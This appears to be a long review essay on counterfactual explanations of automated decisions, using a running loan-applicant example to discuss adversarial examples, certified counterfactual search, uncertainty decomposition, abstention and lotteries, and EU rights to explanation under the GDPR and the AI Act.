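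Freiesleben (2020) reviews this explanation, which goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, alongside others in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples lie in regions too improbable to appear in the training or test data. Ilyas and colleagues argued that models rely on patterns that do predict the class but that people do not use. If they are right, an imperceptible change can remove real evidence, and a nearby flip is less anomalous than it looks.

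Methods for finding counterfactual explanations and methods for constructing attacks do nearly the same thing. The attack DeepFool repeatedly takes the step −s·w/||w||², using the model's local slope as w. For the lender's model, that step takes A to the closest flip point. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* compared Wachter and colleagues' method with two attacks, one of them DeepFool, on neural networks that predict income or recommend whether to release defendants on bail. The average rank correlation between the changes they made was between 0.92 and 0.97, so the methods largely agreed on which features to change most. The paper's theory implies that the methods' results are more similar the closer a case is to the boundary.

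Researchers disagree about whether this makes counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought it was often an unrealistic input. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent. They attribute the apparent difference to meaning, because people can make sense of a change in income but not a change in several hundred pixels.

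Freiesleben counters with the example of an image classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, because some image of a 9 is closest to a given 3, but it has no adversarial examples. On this view, an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. For instance, an applicant might get a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. A lesser difference is that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original, while an attack can succeed even if a closer one exists.

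Judging doubt requires knowing whether the model misclassifies the counterfactual. If an altered image of an 8 still looks like an 8 but the model labels it a 3, the model is wrong about the altered image, and the original may be a clear 8. If the altered image looks like a 3, the original was probably ambiguous. A person can tell which has happened by looking at the two images. The lender cannot check A's counterfactual this way, because nobody can see whether a person with slightly more income and slightly less debt would repay.

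Freiesleben expects fewer misclassified counterfactuals in data such as loan applications than in images, because the features are related in simpler ways and changing only a few of them tends to leave those relationships intact. Even so, *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) warns of an "adversarial trap" in recourse (the steps a person can take to get a better decision). A search for the smallest change may exploit a weakness in the model instead of finding a realistic improvement.

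Distance can still be useful for comparing cases. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's experiment with handwritten digits, mistakes tended to be much closer to a flip point than correct classifications were. Even if every image is close to a flip point by human standards, some can be much closer than others. But adversarial examples show that, without comparing cases, we can't conclude a decision was a close call just because nobody would notice the change that reverses it. A short distance is also a weakness if somebody has a reason to cheat, because attackers choose their changes deliberately.

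### Flips into regions without data

Freiesleben attributes adversarial images partly to training data that cover little of the space of possible images. If so, the closest input with a different label is likely to be one the model has not learned to classify. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines distance with local support, meaning how close the real examples of the other class are.

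They studied models with two parts. An encoder, trained beforehand, turns an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a linear classifier assigns the embedding to a class. They estimate the distance from an embedding z to the boundary as

|g(z)| / (||∇g(z)|| + ε)

where g(z) is the gap between the scores of the two highest-scoring classes, ∇g(z) is the gradient of that gap (how fast it changes as z moves), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the lender's |s|/||w|| again. Because the classifier is linear, it is almost exact for the boundary between those two classes, although it measures distance between embeddings and not between the images themselves. To measure support, they take the distance from z to the 20th nearest real example of the second class. A shorter distance means more support. The idea is close to Dasarathy's nearest unlike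 neighbour, with the 20th neighbour in place of the first.

Gemou and colleagues then tried to flip each prediction. They moved the embedding step by step to raise the score of the second class, within a fixed radius and number of steps. They counted a flip as supported if it ended near real examples of the new class, and as unsupported otherwise. Some predictions did not flip.

On the MNIST digits, the search flipped one model's predictions 65 percentage points more often than another's, though their accuracy differed by only 0.01. The difference was 27 points for chest X-rays and 19 points for film reviews, with similarly small gaps in accuracy. However, the models in each pair had different encoders, and the search used the same radius for both. If one encoder spreads its embeddings more widely, the same radius is smaller relative to that spread, much as changing the units of debt changed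 A's distance.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear classifier from different random starting values. For one encoder of film reviews, the flip rate varied by 33 points while accuracy hardly changed. How close a case is to a counterfactual can therefore depend on random differences in training that barely affect accuracy.

Distance to the boundary helped to predict whether a search would succeed, and adding local support improved the predictions across the datasets. The result for distance is unsurprising because the searches had a fixed radius. Gemou and colleagues predicted whether searches would succeed, not whether the models were wrong, so the result for support does not show that it helps to find wrong predictions.

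The rate of supported flips closely tracked the rate of all flips, so ignoring support would not have changed the comparison between models very much, which favours the defenders of distance. But an individual flip can still be unsupported, and that changes what its closeness means. If the lender has many past customers with finances like A's, some of whom repaid and some of whom defaulted, a close flip coincides with a real mixture of outcomes, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If the lender has never had a customer like A, the model had to extrapolate to place the boundary there, and the uncertainty is epistemic, which distance does not measure.

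Laugel and colleagues (2019) draw a related distinction in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual may lie in an isolated pocket that the model assigns to a class but that contains no correctly classified training example of that class. The lender's linear model has no such pockets because its boundary divides applicants into just two regions, but a model made of many decision trees can have a lot of them.

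A program can avoid empty regions by accepting only counterfactuals where the data are dense. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, add this condition to the usual minimisation problem. The counterfactual must receive the desired decision and lie where the density of real examples of the desired class reaches a chosen minimum. They approximate the density with several normal distributions, so with two features the acceptable regions are ellipses. The program finds the closest counterfactual in each region and keeps the closest one overall.

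The result is a more plausible counterfactual, but its distance is no longer a margin. Suppose that customers who repay are dense enough only within 1.0 of an income of 1.2 and a debt of −0.9. A is 0.08 from the boundary but 0.58 from that region, and B is 1.0 from the boundary but 1.5 from the region. Even an applicant exactly on the boundary is at least 0.5 from the region. Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier never makes a mistake, the closest plausible counterfactual depends only on the data, not on the classifier. The distance to a plausible counterfactual may be useful to an applicant who wants advice, but it does not show how close the decision was.

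### Searches that miss the closest flip

Since a search can overestimate an input margin but never underestimate it, a poor search makes borderline cases look safe.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, measured the size of this error for random forests. A forest divides the space of inputs into boxes and makes the same decision everywhere within a box. The distance to a single box is easy to calculate from how far the case lies outside the box's range on each feature, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the forest. Khouna and colleagues' program extracts the boxes once and groups them inside larger ones. It then skips any group whose nearest edge is no closer than the best counterfactual found so far. Since the skipped boxes cannot contain a closer counterfactual, the one it returns is certain to be the closest.

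They used these certified distances to check four heuristic programs on five datasets, with forests of 100 trees. Such programs take shortcuts and cannot guarantee the closest counterfactual. The average distances from these four were up to 4.8 times the minimum. One program, which alters the path a case takes through individual trees, found no counterfactual for between 41 and 93 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, although one always existed.

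An error of 4.8 times would turn A's distance of 0.08 into 0.38. With σ = 0.1, that would lower the calculated flip probability from 21 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. The error can also vary from one case to the next, so ranking cases by distance may put them in the wrong order, which would not happen if every distance were too long by the same factor. Khouna and colleagues point out that this variation can be unfair to the people who receive the worse explanations.

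Not all of the excess distance is a mistake. One of the four programs, LIRE, considers only boxes that contain training data. Its distances averaged between 1.1 and 3.4 times the minimum, presumably in part because the closest box was often empty. A certified search has no such restriction, so it can end in the kind of pocket that worried Laugel and colleagues. Khouna and colleagues' program lets users exclude implausible boxes beforehand, but it then certifies only the distance to the remaining boxes.

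For large forests, one version of the program stops after extracting a million boxes. The closest box it has found with the desired decision, at distance U, gives an upper limit on the true distance. Any closer box must lie in the part of the space the program has not yet resolved, which starts at distance L, so the true distance is at least the smaller of U and L. If U is 0.3 and L is 0.2, the true distance is between 0.2 and 0.3. If U is 0.3 and L is 0.4, it is exactly 0.3. The upper and lower limits coincided in every test, even for forests of 1,000 trees. A user who wants to know whether a case is safely far from the boundary needs the lower limit, which an ordinary search does not provide.

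Certified distances are harder to obtain for neural networks. In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) ran exact solvers for up to a minute per case on networks of up to eight layers. The solvers certified the closest counterfactual in 3,448 of 5,400 cases. DASH, their faster search method, came within 1 per cent of the certified distance in 82.7 per cent of those cases. But DASH does not certify its own results, and the cases that the solvers could not finish may also be harder for it.

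Of the older programs tested, the most successful at finding close counterfactuals returned a valid one in 93.6 per cent of 9,000 cases. Its distance was within 5 per cent of the shortest found by any of the heuristic programs in only 41.1 per cent. A user who checked only that the counterfactual changed the decision would not notice when a closer one existed. The best program also depended on the data. On measurements of gene activity in blood cells, the older program did better than DASH under two of the three distance measures.

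Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, compute counterfactuals that are guaranteed to change the decision across a whole region of inputs. Their simplest example, put in the lender's terms, is a rule that approves anyone who has a guarantor or who has both a job and savings. An applicant with only a job could be approved by adding either a guarantor or savings. These two counterfactuals are equally close, but approval would still depend on the job only if the applicant added savings. An error in the employment record could therefore undo that counterfactual but not the one that adds a guarantor.

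### Limits on which features may change

Many programs let users restrict counterfactuals to changes that a person could make. For example, Pal and colleagues' program can keep a person's location fixed and rule out a lower age. They found that two programs designed for attacks mostly produced inputs that changed the decision but broke these limits.

Limits on which features can change, and by how much, can alter a case's distance without changing its score or decision. If A can change only income, the distance rises from 0.08 to 0.1. If A can change only debt, it rises to 0.13. If A can change only debt and cannot reduce it by more than 0.1, no permitted counterfactual exists, although the model still gives A a 0.45 chance of repaying. Measuring certainty by distance would therefore make A's refusal look maximally certain.

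A limit can even rule out very close counterfactuals for every case. In the test on blood cells, Pal and colleagues required every counterfactual to raise the activity of at least two genes by at least 0.05 each, so even a cell right next to the boundary had to move at least that far.

The lender needs different limits on which inputs can vary, depending on whether it wants to advise A or check the decision. Suppose its model also used date of birth. For advice, the lender should keep the date fixed, because A cannot change it. To check whether an error in the records could have caused the refusal, the lender should let the date vary, because a clerk may have mistyped it. In that check, it should keep A's income fixed if it has already confirmed the figure against a payslip, even though raising that income may be the most useful advice.

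## The view that a system should explain its uncertainty, not only a changed decision

Applicant A learns from a counterfactual explanation that slightly better finances would have reversed the refusal, but neither A nor a loan officer checking the case learns why the model puts the chance of repayment so close to even. Sokol and colleagues think most explanation methods have this fault, because they start from a model's final yes or no and ignore any estimate of uncertainty that comes with it. They want counterfactual explanations to use separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, since the two require different responses.

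### Two applicants with the same probability

Suppose applicants C and D both get a repayment probability of 0.45, like A. The lender has records of 200 borrowers with finances like C's, and 90 of them repaid. It has never lent to anyone like D. To tell these cases apart, the lender trains ten models on different random samples of its records. All ten give C about 0.45. For D, five give 0.85 and five give 0.05, because nothing in the records rules out either answer.

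Sokol and colleagues measure uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome ranges from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (even odds). The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ten models' average probability. The aleatoric part is the average of the models' individual entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder.

| Applicant | Probabilities from the ten models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
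|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.45 from all ten | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| D | 0.85 from five, 0.05 from five | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

More records like C's would not help, but a new feature such as payment history might. For D, the lender needs records of similar people, which it could buy from another lender or get by making a few trial loans. Until then, D's closest counterfactual is not very useful, because the ten models have different boundaries.

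Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn this view into a procedure. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system reports a lack of data instead of giving an ordinary explanation. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a counterfactual, which is likely to be close to the original input. If both are low, it lists the features that mattered most to the prediction.

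They tested whether counterfactuals are closer where aleatoric uncertainty is high, using the nearest training example of another class as the counterfactual. With a measure of uncertainty based on neighbouring examples, the rank correlation between uncertainty and distance was between −0.45 and −0.89 on ten datasets. Part of this correlation is built in, because both quantities depend on which examples are nearby. With the entropy measure in the table above, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to 0.30 and was positive on two datasets, contrary to the expected pattern. A close counterfactual is therefore at best a rough sign of mixed outcomes.

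The uncertainty estimates also depend on the kind of model the lender uses. Sokol and colleagues show that a flexible classifier may be unable to classify a point far from any data, while a linear one trained on the same data is fairly confident about it. Ten linear models might therefore agree about someone unlike any past customer, and the lender could mistake their agreement for evidence that the prediction is reliable. Sokol and colleagues concede that reliable estimates are hard to get and sometimes impossible, and that a plain yes or no may be enough when little is at stake.

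### Forests that can answer "undecided"

Zhang, Quost and Masson (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Cautious Random Forests*, start with a model that can return both classes instead of choosing one. In an ordinary random forest, each tree sorts a case into a small group of training examples, called a leaf, and votes according to the outcomes there. In a cautious forest, the size of the leaf matters too. If a leaf holds N borrowers and n of them repaid, the tree gives a range of probabilities:

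from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s)

Here s acts as a number of extra borrowers with unknown outcomes. Zhang and colleagues set it to 2. A leaf with one borrower, who repaid, gives a range of 0.33 to 1, while a leaf with 18 borrowers who all repaid gives a range of 0.9 to 1.

A tree votes to approve if its whole range is at or above 0.5, votes to refuse if its whole range is at or below 0.5, and is otherwise undecided. With equally weighted trees, the forest approves if more than half of the trees vote to approve, and refuses if more than half vote to refuse. Otherwise, the answer is indeterminate.

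Suppose that 44 of 100 trees vote to approve one applicant, 38 vote to refuse and 18 are undecided. For another applicant, the numbers are 20, 15 and 65. Zhang and colleagues measure indeterminacy by adding the share of trees on the smaller side, which they link to aleatoric uncertainty, to the undecided share, which they link to epistemic uncertainty. An answer is indeterminate if the total is 0.5 or more. The totals here are 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56 and 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.80, so both answers are indeterminate, the first mostly because the trees conflict and the second mostly because the data are thin.

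Conflict between trees is rarely enough by itself to make a prediction uncertain. If no tree is undecided, a vote of 51 to 49 still counts as a firm approval. But regions with mixed outcomes usually produce undecided trees too. Zhang and colleagues let each tree keep splitting until every leaf contained only one class, which leaves very small leaves where the classes mix.

For each indeterminate case, their program looks for two counterfactuals, the closest input that the forest would firmly approve and the closest it would firmly refuse. Comparing them shows which class is nearer and which features keep the case undecided. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, adding a closed loop makes it a 9, and adding a bar that sticks out to the right makes it a 4. Like Khouna and colleagues' program, it skips distant boxes of inputs. It also rejects candidates that are much more isolated than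 their neighbours in the training data.

On ten datasets, the program found closer counterfactuals than four other methods and changed fewer than three features on average. About 90 per cent or more of its counterfactuals passed the test for isolation. The comparison is a little unfair to three of the other methods, because the program starts from their results and can only improve on them. The program was slower, taking 0.6 to 5.7 seconds per counterfactual.

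Zhang and colleagues want to save experts time in settling indeterminate cases, but their experiments measured only the counterfactuals and the speed of the search. How much an expert would gain probably depends on why the case is uncertain. If a slightly higher income would lead to a firm approval, the expert can check the income figure. If the data are thin, the closest input with a firm decision may just describe someone more like the lender's past customers. The expert then learns what is unusual about the applicant, but not whether the applicant will repay.

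### The nearest input with less uncertainty

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) look for a small change to an input that would make a model more certain, whether or not the decision changes. They call this a counterfactual latent uncertainty explanation, or CLUE. They argue that an uncertain prediction may depend heavily on accidents of training, such as random starting values. An explanation of the prediction would then mostly describe those accidents, so they explain the uncertainty instead.

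They work with Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many possible settings of a network's weights and give more influence to settings that fit the data well. To keep the changed input realistic, they add a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks trained on real data, one of which compresses an input x₀ into a short code z while the other turns a code back into an input x(z). The search changes the code, not the input itself, to minimise

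H(x(z)) + λ‖x(z) − x₀‖₁

where H is the network's uncertainty about the outcome, the other term is the sum of the changes to the features, and λ sets how much those changes count. The program begins with the code for the original input. In each round it turns the code into an input, calculates the sum, and adjusts the code in the direction that reduces it. It stops after at most 35 rounds and highlights the features that differ from the original.

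The lender's original model is most uncertain at a score of 0. A scores just below that, so a small drop in income would make the model more certain of the refusal. A CLUE might therefore describe someone who earns slightly less than A. That could help a loan officer who wants to know which figures make the case difficult, but it would be absurd to advise A to earn less.

A search for low uncertainty can go wrong in the same way as a search for a changed decision. Antorán and colleagues show that one step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest can turn a digit into a noisy image that the network classifies confidently. To test whether CLUEs remove real uncertainty, they trained a generative model on real data, treated it as the truth, and drew artificial data from it. They could then calculate how uncertain each outcome really was before and after a change. On images of digits,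 CLUE balanced removing uncertainty and staying close to the original better than two rival methods did. On law school data with only four features, CLUE did worse than a method that replaces selected features with values expected from the rest.

They also ran a study with machine learning graduate students, ten for each method. Each student saw one case where a model was uncertain and a similar one where it was certain, then judged whether the model would be certain about a third. Students were right 82 per cent of the time when CLUE had produced the certain case, 62 per cent when another person had chosen it, 62 per cent when it was random, and 53 per cent with the one-step method. This is good evidence that CLUEs help technically trained people predict when a model will be uncertain. The students did not judge whether any prediction was correct.

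One uncertain input can have several CLUEs, and a user who sees only one may think it shows the only cause of the uncertainty. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore returns a varied set, all within a fixed distance of the original input in latent space. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a faster version that learns general changes for turning uncertain inputs into certain ones, so it doesn't need a new search for each input.

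### Counterfactuals that are not borderline themselves

With a threshold of 0.5, the closest valid counterfactual to a refusal has a prediction that is about as uncertain as possible. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) think such a borderline example is a poor explanation. They want a counterfactual to be realistic, which they link to low epistemic uncertainty, and unambiguous, which they link to low aleatoric uncertainty.

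Their method uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. At each step it finds the feature with the most influence on the probability of the desired class, averaged over the ensemble, and changes that feature by a fixed amount. It stops when the average probability reaches a chosen level or the steps run out. The method needs no separate measure of uncertainty, because the average can approach 1 only if nearly all the networks confidently predict the desired class.

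Schut and colleagues compared their method with the adversarial attack they had adapted and with a method that uses autoencoders. Their method had the best scores for realism on handwritten digits, breast cancer measurements and Boston house prices, but its changes were two to three times as large as the attack's.

These larger changes no longer show how close the original decision was. If the lender gives only counterfactuals with a 0.90 probability of repayment, A's distance rises from 0.08 to 0.96 and B's from 1.0 to 1.88. B was more than twelve times as far from the boundary as A, but B's counterfactual is only about twice as far away as A's. A gets a better idea of what a safe application looks like, but can no longer tell that the refusal was narrow.

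Sokol and colleagues doubt that a high probability is enough to make a counterfactual realistic. In their tests on nine datasets, requiring low epistemic uncertainty produced counterfactuals closer to real examples than maximising the probability alone. They then built a method that first raises the probability while keeping epistemic uncertainty low, and reduces aleatoric uncertainty once the decision has changed. Without a penalty for distance, its counterfactuals were clearly classified but far from the original. Adding the penalty made the method competitive with four existing ones, though its counterfactuals were less clearly classified.

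A user can also check how certain the model is about a counterfactual produced by another method. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, recommend running a network many times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). If the predictions vary a lot, the counterfactual is doubtful. They also use trust scores, which compare distances to training examples of different classes.

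In one of their examples, a network had misclassified a 5 as a 3, and two methods offered images that it would classify as a 5. Over 100 runs, the altered image from a method guided by typical examples of each digit had an average probability of only 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The nearest real 5 averaged 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.03, but differed more from the original. The raw softmax score would have been a poor check, since the same kind of network often gave a picture of a shirt a probability of about 99 per cent of being an 8.

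### Explaining why a system declined to decide

A system that can estimate its uncertainty can also abstain, usually by passing the case to a person. Researchers call this a reject option. The term is confusing in lending, because a "rejected" case is one the system has left undecided, not a denied application. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) uses counterfactuals to explain abstentions by classifiers that compare each case with learned typical examples. The counterfactual is a similar input on which the system would not have abstained.

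Suppose the lender abstains whenever the probability of repayment is between 0.35 and 0.65. A is now 0.17 from an automatic refusal and 0.33 from an automatic approval. A loan officer can learn more from these two distances than from the original 0.08, because they show how far A's finances would have to move in either direction before the lender trusted the model to decide.

*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) extends the idea to any classifier by fitting a simpler model to the abstentions around a case. In its experiments, counterfactuals computed from the simpler model were short but identified fewer of the relevant features than the simpler model did. A loan officer who relied on such a counterfactual might check one doubtful figure and miss another.

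### The price of abstaining

Abstention creates review work. If income and debt are independent and normally distributed, about 20 per cent of applicants fall between 0.35 and 0.65, so a lender with 10,000 applicants has to review about 2,000 of them. Zhang and colleagues warn that leaving every indeterminate case to experts would be very demanding, so they want counterfactuals to speed up the work.

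Abstention also moves the problem of close calls to new thresholds. An applicant at 0.34 now gets an automatic refusal, while one at 0.36 gets a human review. The cautious forest has the same problem. If 50 of 100 trees vote to approve and 20 are undecided, the answer is indeterminate, but one more vote to approve makes it a firm approval. Adding another band of doubt around each edge of the first would create more edges with the same problem.

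A defender of abstention can reply that the lender should choose the edges according to the cost of mistakes. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 in either direction, and a review costs 0.35 and always finds the right answer. At a 0.35 probability of repayment, an automatic refusal has an expected cost of 0.35, the same as a review, so the lender loses almost nothing by treating a case just inside the edge like one just outside. This is a good answer for the lender, but an applicant at 0.34 who would have repaid is still refused without a review.

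Rationing reviews by cost also changes their order. With the cautious lender's threshold of 0.90, a perfect review saves an expected 0.89 for an applicant at 0.89 and 0.5 for an applicant with even odds. Sorting by entropy would put the applicant with even odds first, although that applicant is clearly below the threshold.

These savings depend on what the reviewer can find out. A loan officer who sees only C's income and debt has no more information than the model, and refusing C will still be wrong 45 per cent of the time. A review of C is worth paying for only if it adds new facts, such as payment history. For D, the officer may already know something useful, perhaps from working with similar borrowers at another bank. If the bank relied on an estimate of total uncertainty, it would send both cases to review without telling the officer what to look for.

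### Drawing lots among near ties

When a good is scarce and nobody can find out more, the decision-maker could draw lots. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends this with the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. In this account, giving a chance to everyone who has a claim to the good respects all their claims, even those of the people who lose.

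The argument applies only to scarce goods, so it does not cover a lender that can fund everyone above its threshold. Suppose a lender can fund one more loan and has two applicants, with repayment probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. A fixed ranking always gives the loan to the first applicant. If other lenders use similar models, they may all refuse the second applicant by the same narrow margin, whereas independent lotteries would give that applicant a separate chance at each lender.

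Lotteries can also help decision-makers learn. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* points out that decision-makers who consistently choose the same candidates can't learn about the others. This matters most for applicants like D, because a few loans to such people would reduce the lender's epistemic uncertainty about the next one, whereas the lender already knows the odds for applicants like C.

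The most serious objection is that even a small difference in probability is a reason to prefer one person. If the probabilities are calibrated, an even lottery between the two applicants lowers the expected repayment rate from 52 to 50 per cent, or 20 more defaults over 1,000 such pairs. If the scarce good were a medical treatment and the probabilities were chances of survival, there would be 20 more deaths, which would be hard to justify to the patients' families on grounds of fairness.

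The objection is much weaker if the ranking is unreliable. If half of a set of equally good models rank the second applicant above the first, the lender has no good evidence that a lottery would lead to a worse choice. The case for drawing lots therefore depends on how much the models' estimates differ, as well as on the gap between two scores. A lottery limited to near ties also needs a rule for who counts as nearly tied, and someone just outside that group gets no chance. The lender could avoid this by giving everyone a chance that rises gradually with the score, but it would then sometimes pass over a clearly stronger applicant for a weaker one.

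## Counterfactuals as a ground for contesting close decisions

Some defenders of counterfactual explanations would give one to applicant A even if it revealed nothing about uncertainty. They think the lender owes A this explanation because A has to live with the refusal, whether or not the refusal is likely to be a mistake.

Wachter and colleagues give counterfactual explanations three purposes: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better one. None of these requires the decision to be doubtful. They want explanations for approvals as well as refusals, and note that "accurate decisions can produce unfavourable results". They suggest that someone who receives an accurate but unfavourable decision may prefer to change their circumstances and apply again.

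They do not treat narrow decisions as a special case. They think the size of the change matters mainly for choosing which counterfactual to give, and even then a varied set may be more helpful than the closest one. They do not support the view that a £50 gap proves a mistake, although they would want an applicant to be able to check the £50 figure.

### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Wachter and colleagues also argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

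The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The company disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already done enough. CK then went to another court in Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to know.

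The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, entitles CK to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

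The Court added that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That is very close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court offered it only as one possibility. The ruling does not require companies to use counterfactuals, find the closest one, tell people how narrow a decision was, or estimate its uncertainty or the chance that it is wrong.

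Companies do not have to disclose the full algorithm. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of scores calculated in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that a complex formula would not by itself explain enough, because most people could not understand it. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

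The requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" matters for counterfactuals too. The information CK received suggested that she had very good credit, although the real assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. From a counterfactual based on the score she was shown, she would have learned how to change a result that was already good. A useful counterfactual had to be based on the assessment that led to the refusal.

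### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, if a decision that significantly affects someone relied on a high-risk AI system, they can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. As agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains, the duty falls on the organisation that used the system, not on the one that built it. The right can apply even if a loan officer made the final decision. Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals or close decisions.

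It is not entirely clear whether applicants can already use this right. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to the systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, while provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to be in force already.

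However, the rule that makes a system "high-risk" is in one of the postponed sections, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the postponed uses. A lender could argue that its model will not legally be high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can invoke Article 86 against it before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Until a court settles the point, the GDPR is a safer basis for a request about a fully automated refusal.

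### When a small data error decides the case

Suppose the lender recorded A's income as 0.1 lower than it really is. With the correct figure, A has average income and average debt, scores exactly 0 and gets the loan. The same correction would leave B far short, so an error of this size gives A, but not B, a possible ground for contesting the refusal.

The counterfactual shows A where to look for an error, though it does not show that the lender made one. Wachter and colleagues point out that the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data but does not require companies to identify the records that most influenced a decision. Without that information, a person might have to check tens of thousands of items. A letter about income and debt narrows the search to a few payslips and statements.

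This use also avoids a common criticism of counterfactuals, that they change one feature as though it were unrelated to the others. A real change of income often comes with a change of job, but a clerk can mistype an income without altering anything else in the file. Wachter and colleagues therefore think it sensible to treat errors in different features as independent.

A large gap can also expose an error. Suppose the lender confused B with someone with the same name, and B's debt is really 1.2 below average instead of 0.6 above it. B's correct score is 0.2, which is enough for approval. A letter telling B to pay off a large debt would give B strong reason to suspect an error in the file. People can therefore use counterfactuals to contest clear decisions as well as close ones, although a smaller error is enough to change the outcome in a close case.

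The outcome after A reports an error depends on how the lender reconsiders the case. Wachter and colleagues describe several possibilities under the GDPR. The lender might rerun the model on the corrected data, with or without a person overseeing it, and A would get the loan. A person might instead weigh the model's assessment against A's objections, or ignore the model and make a new decision, in which case A's distance from the model's threshold no longer matters.

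If the records are correct, the close counterfactual does not show that the refusal was a mistake, because 55 of 100 people like A would default. It also does not show that the threshold is unjust, because lowering it to −0.2 would get A the loan but leave somebody with a score of −0.21 with the same complaint. A may still have a good argument that the lender is too cautious, but it would have to rest on the costs and benefits of lending, not on how narrowly A missed out.

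### Grounds that a close counterfactual can hide

A close counterfactual may distract a person from the best reason to contest a decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around what is easiest to change can hide how much a decision depended on something the person cannot change, such as race.

Suppose the lender's model also deducts 1 point from anyone born abroad. Applicant E was born abroad and has average debt and an income 0.4 above average. E's score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, the same as A's. The lender can truthfully tell E that an income 0.1 higher would have been enough. But E would have passed easily without the deduction. E cannot challenge the deduction without knowing about it.

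A counterfactual search that is allowed to change features such as race can reveal that a decision depends on them. In Wachter and colleagues' law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the predicted grades depended on race. They caution that race may still have affected a decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give for a refusal, usually no more than four. One officially suggested method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. This would put birthplace first in E's letter and income first in both A's and B's, so A would not learn that the refusal was narrow. Barocas and colleagues link each approach to a different idea of respect for people, in which the lender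 either explains what counted against them, as with principal reasons, or what they could do about it, as with counterfactuals.

### From a changed feature to a real action

Even as practical advice, a counterfactual depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Barocas and colleagues' first concern is that features are not actions. To increase income, A has to find a better-paid job, work more hours or wait for a raise, and each of these may affect other features.

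Suppose the model also adds 0.5 points for every standard deviation of time in the current job, and A's time is average. A moves to a job that raises income by the 0.1 the letter suggested. That adds 0.2 points, but the move also cuts A's time in the job by 0.6 standard deviations, which subtracts 0.3. A's score falls from −0.2 to −0.3. The letter did not mention time in the job because A did not need to change it. Side effects of this size are especially likely to make advice fail in close cases, where the recommended change adds only a fraction of a point.

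A change can also help an applicant only up to a point. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that scores people with two to four years in their job higher than those with five or more. Somebody who stays longer than the letter recommended could then be refused again. Lenders retrain their models too, so the advice may be out of date by the time A has followed it.

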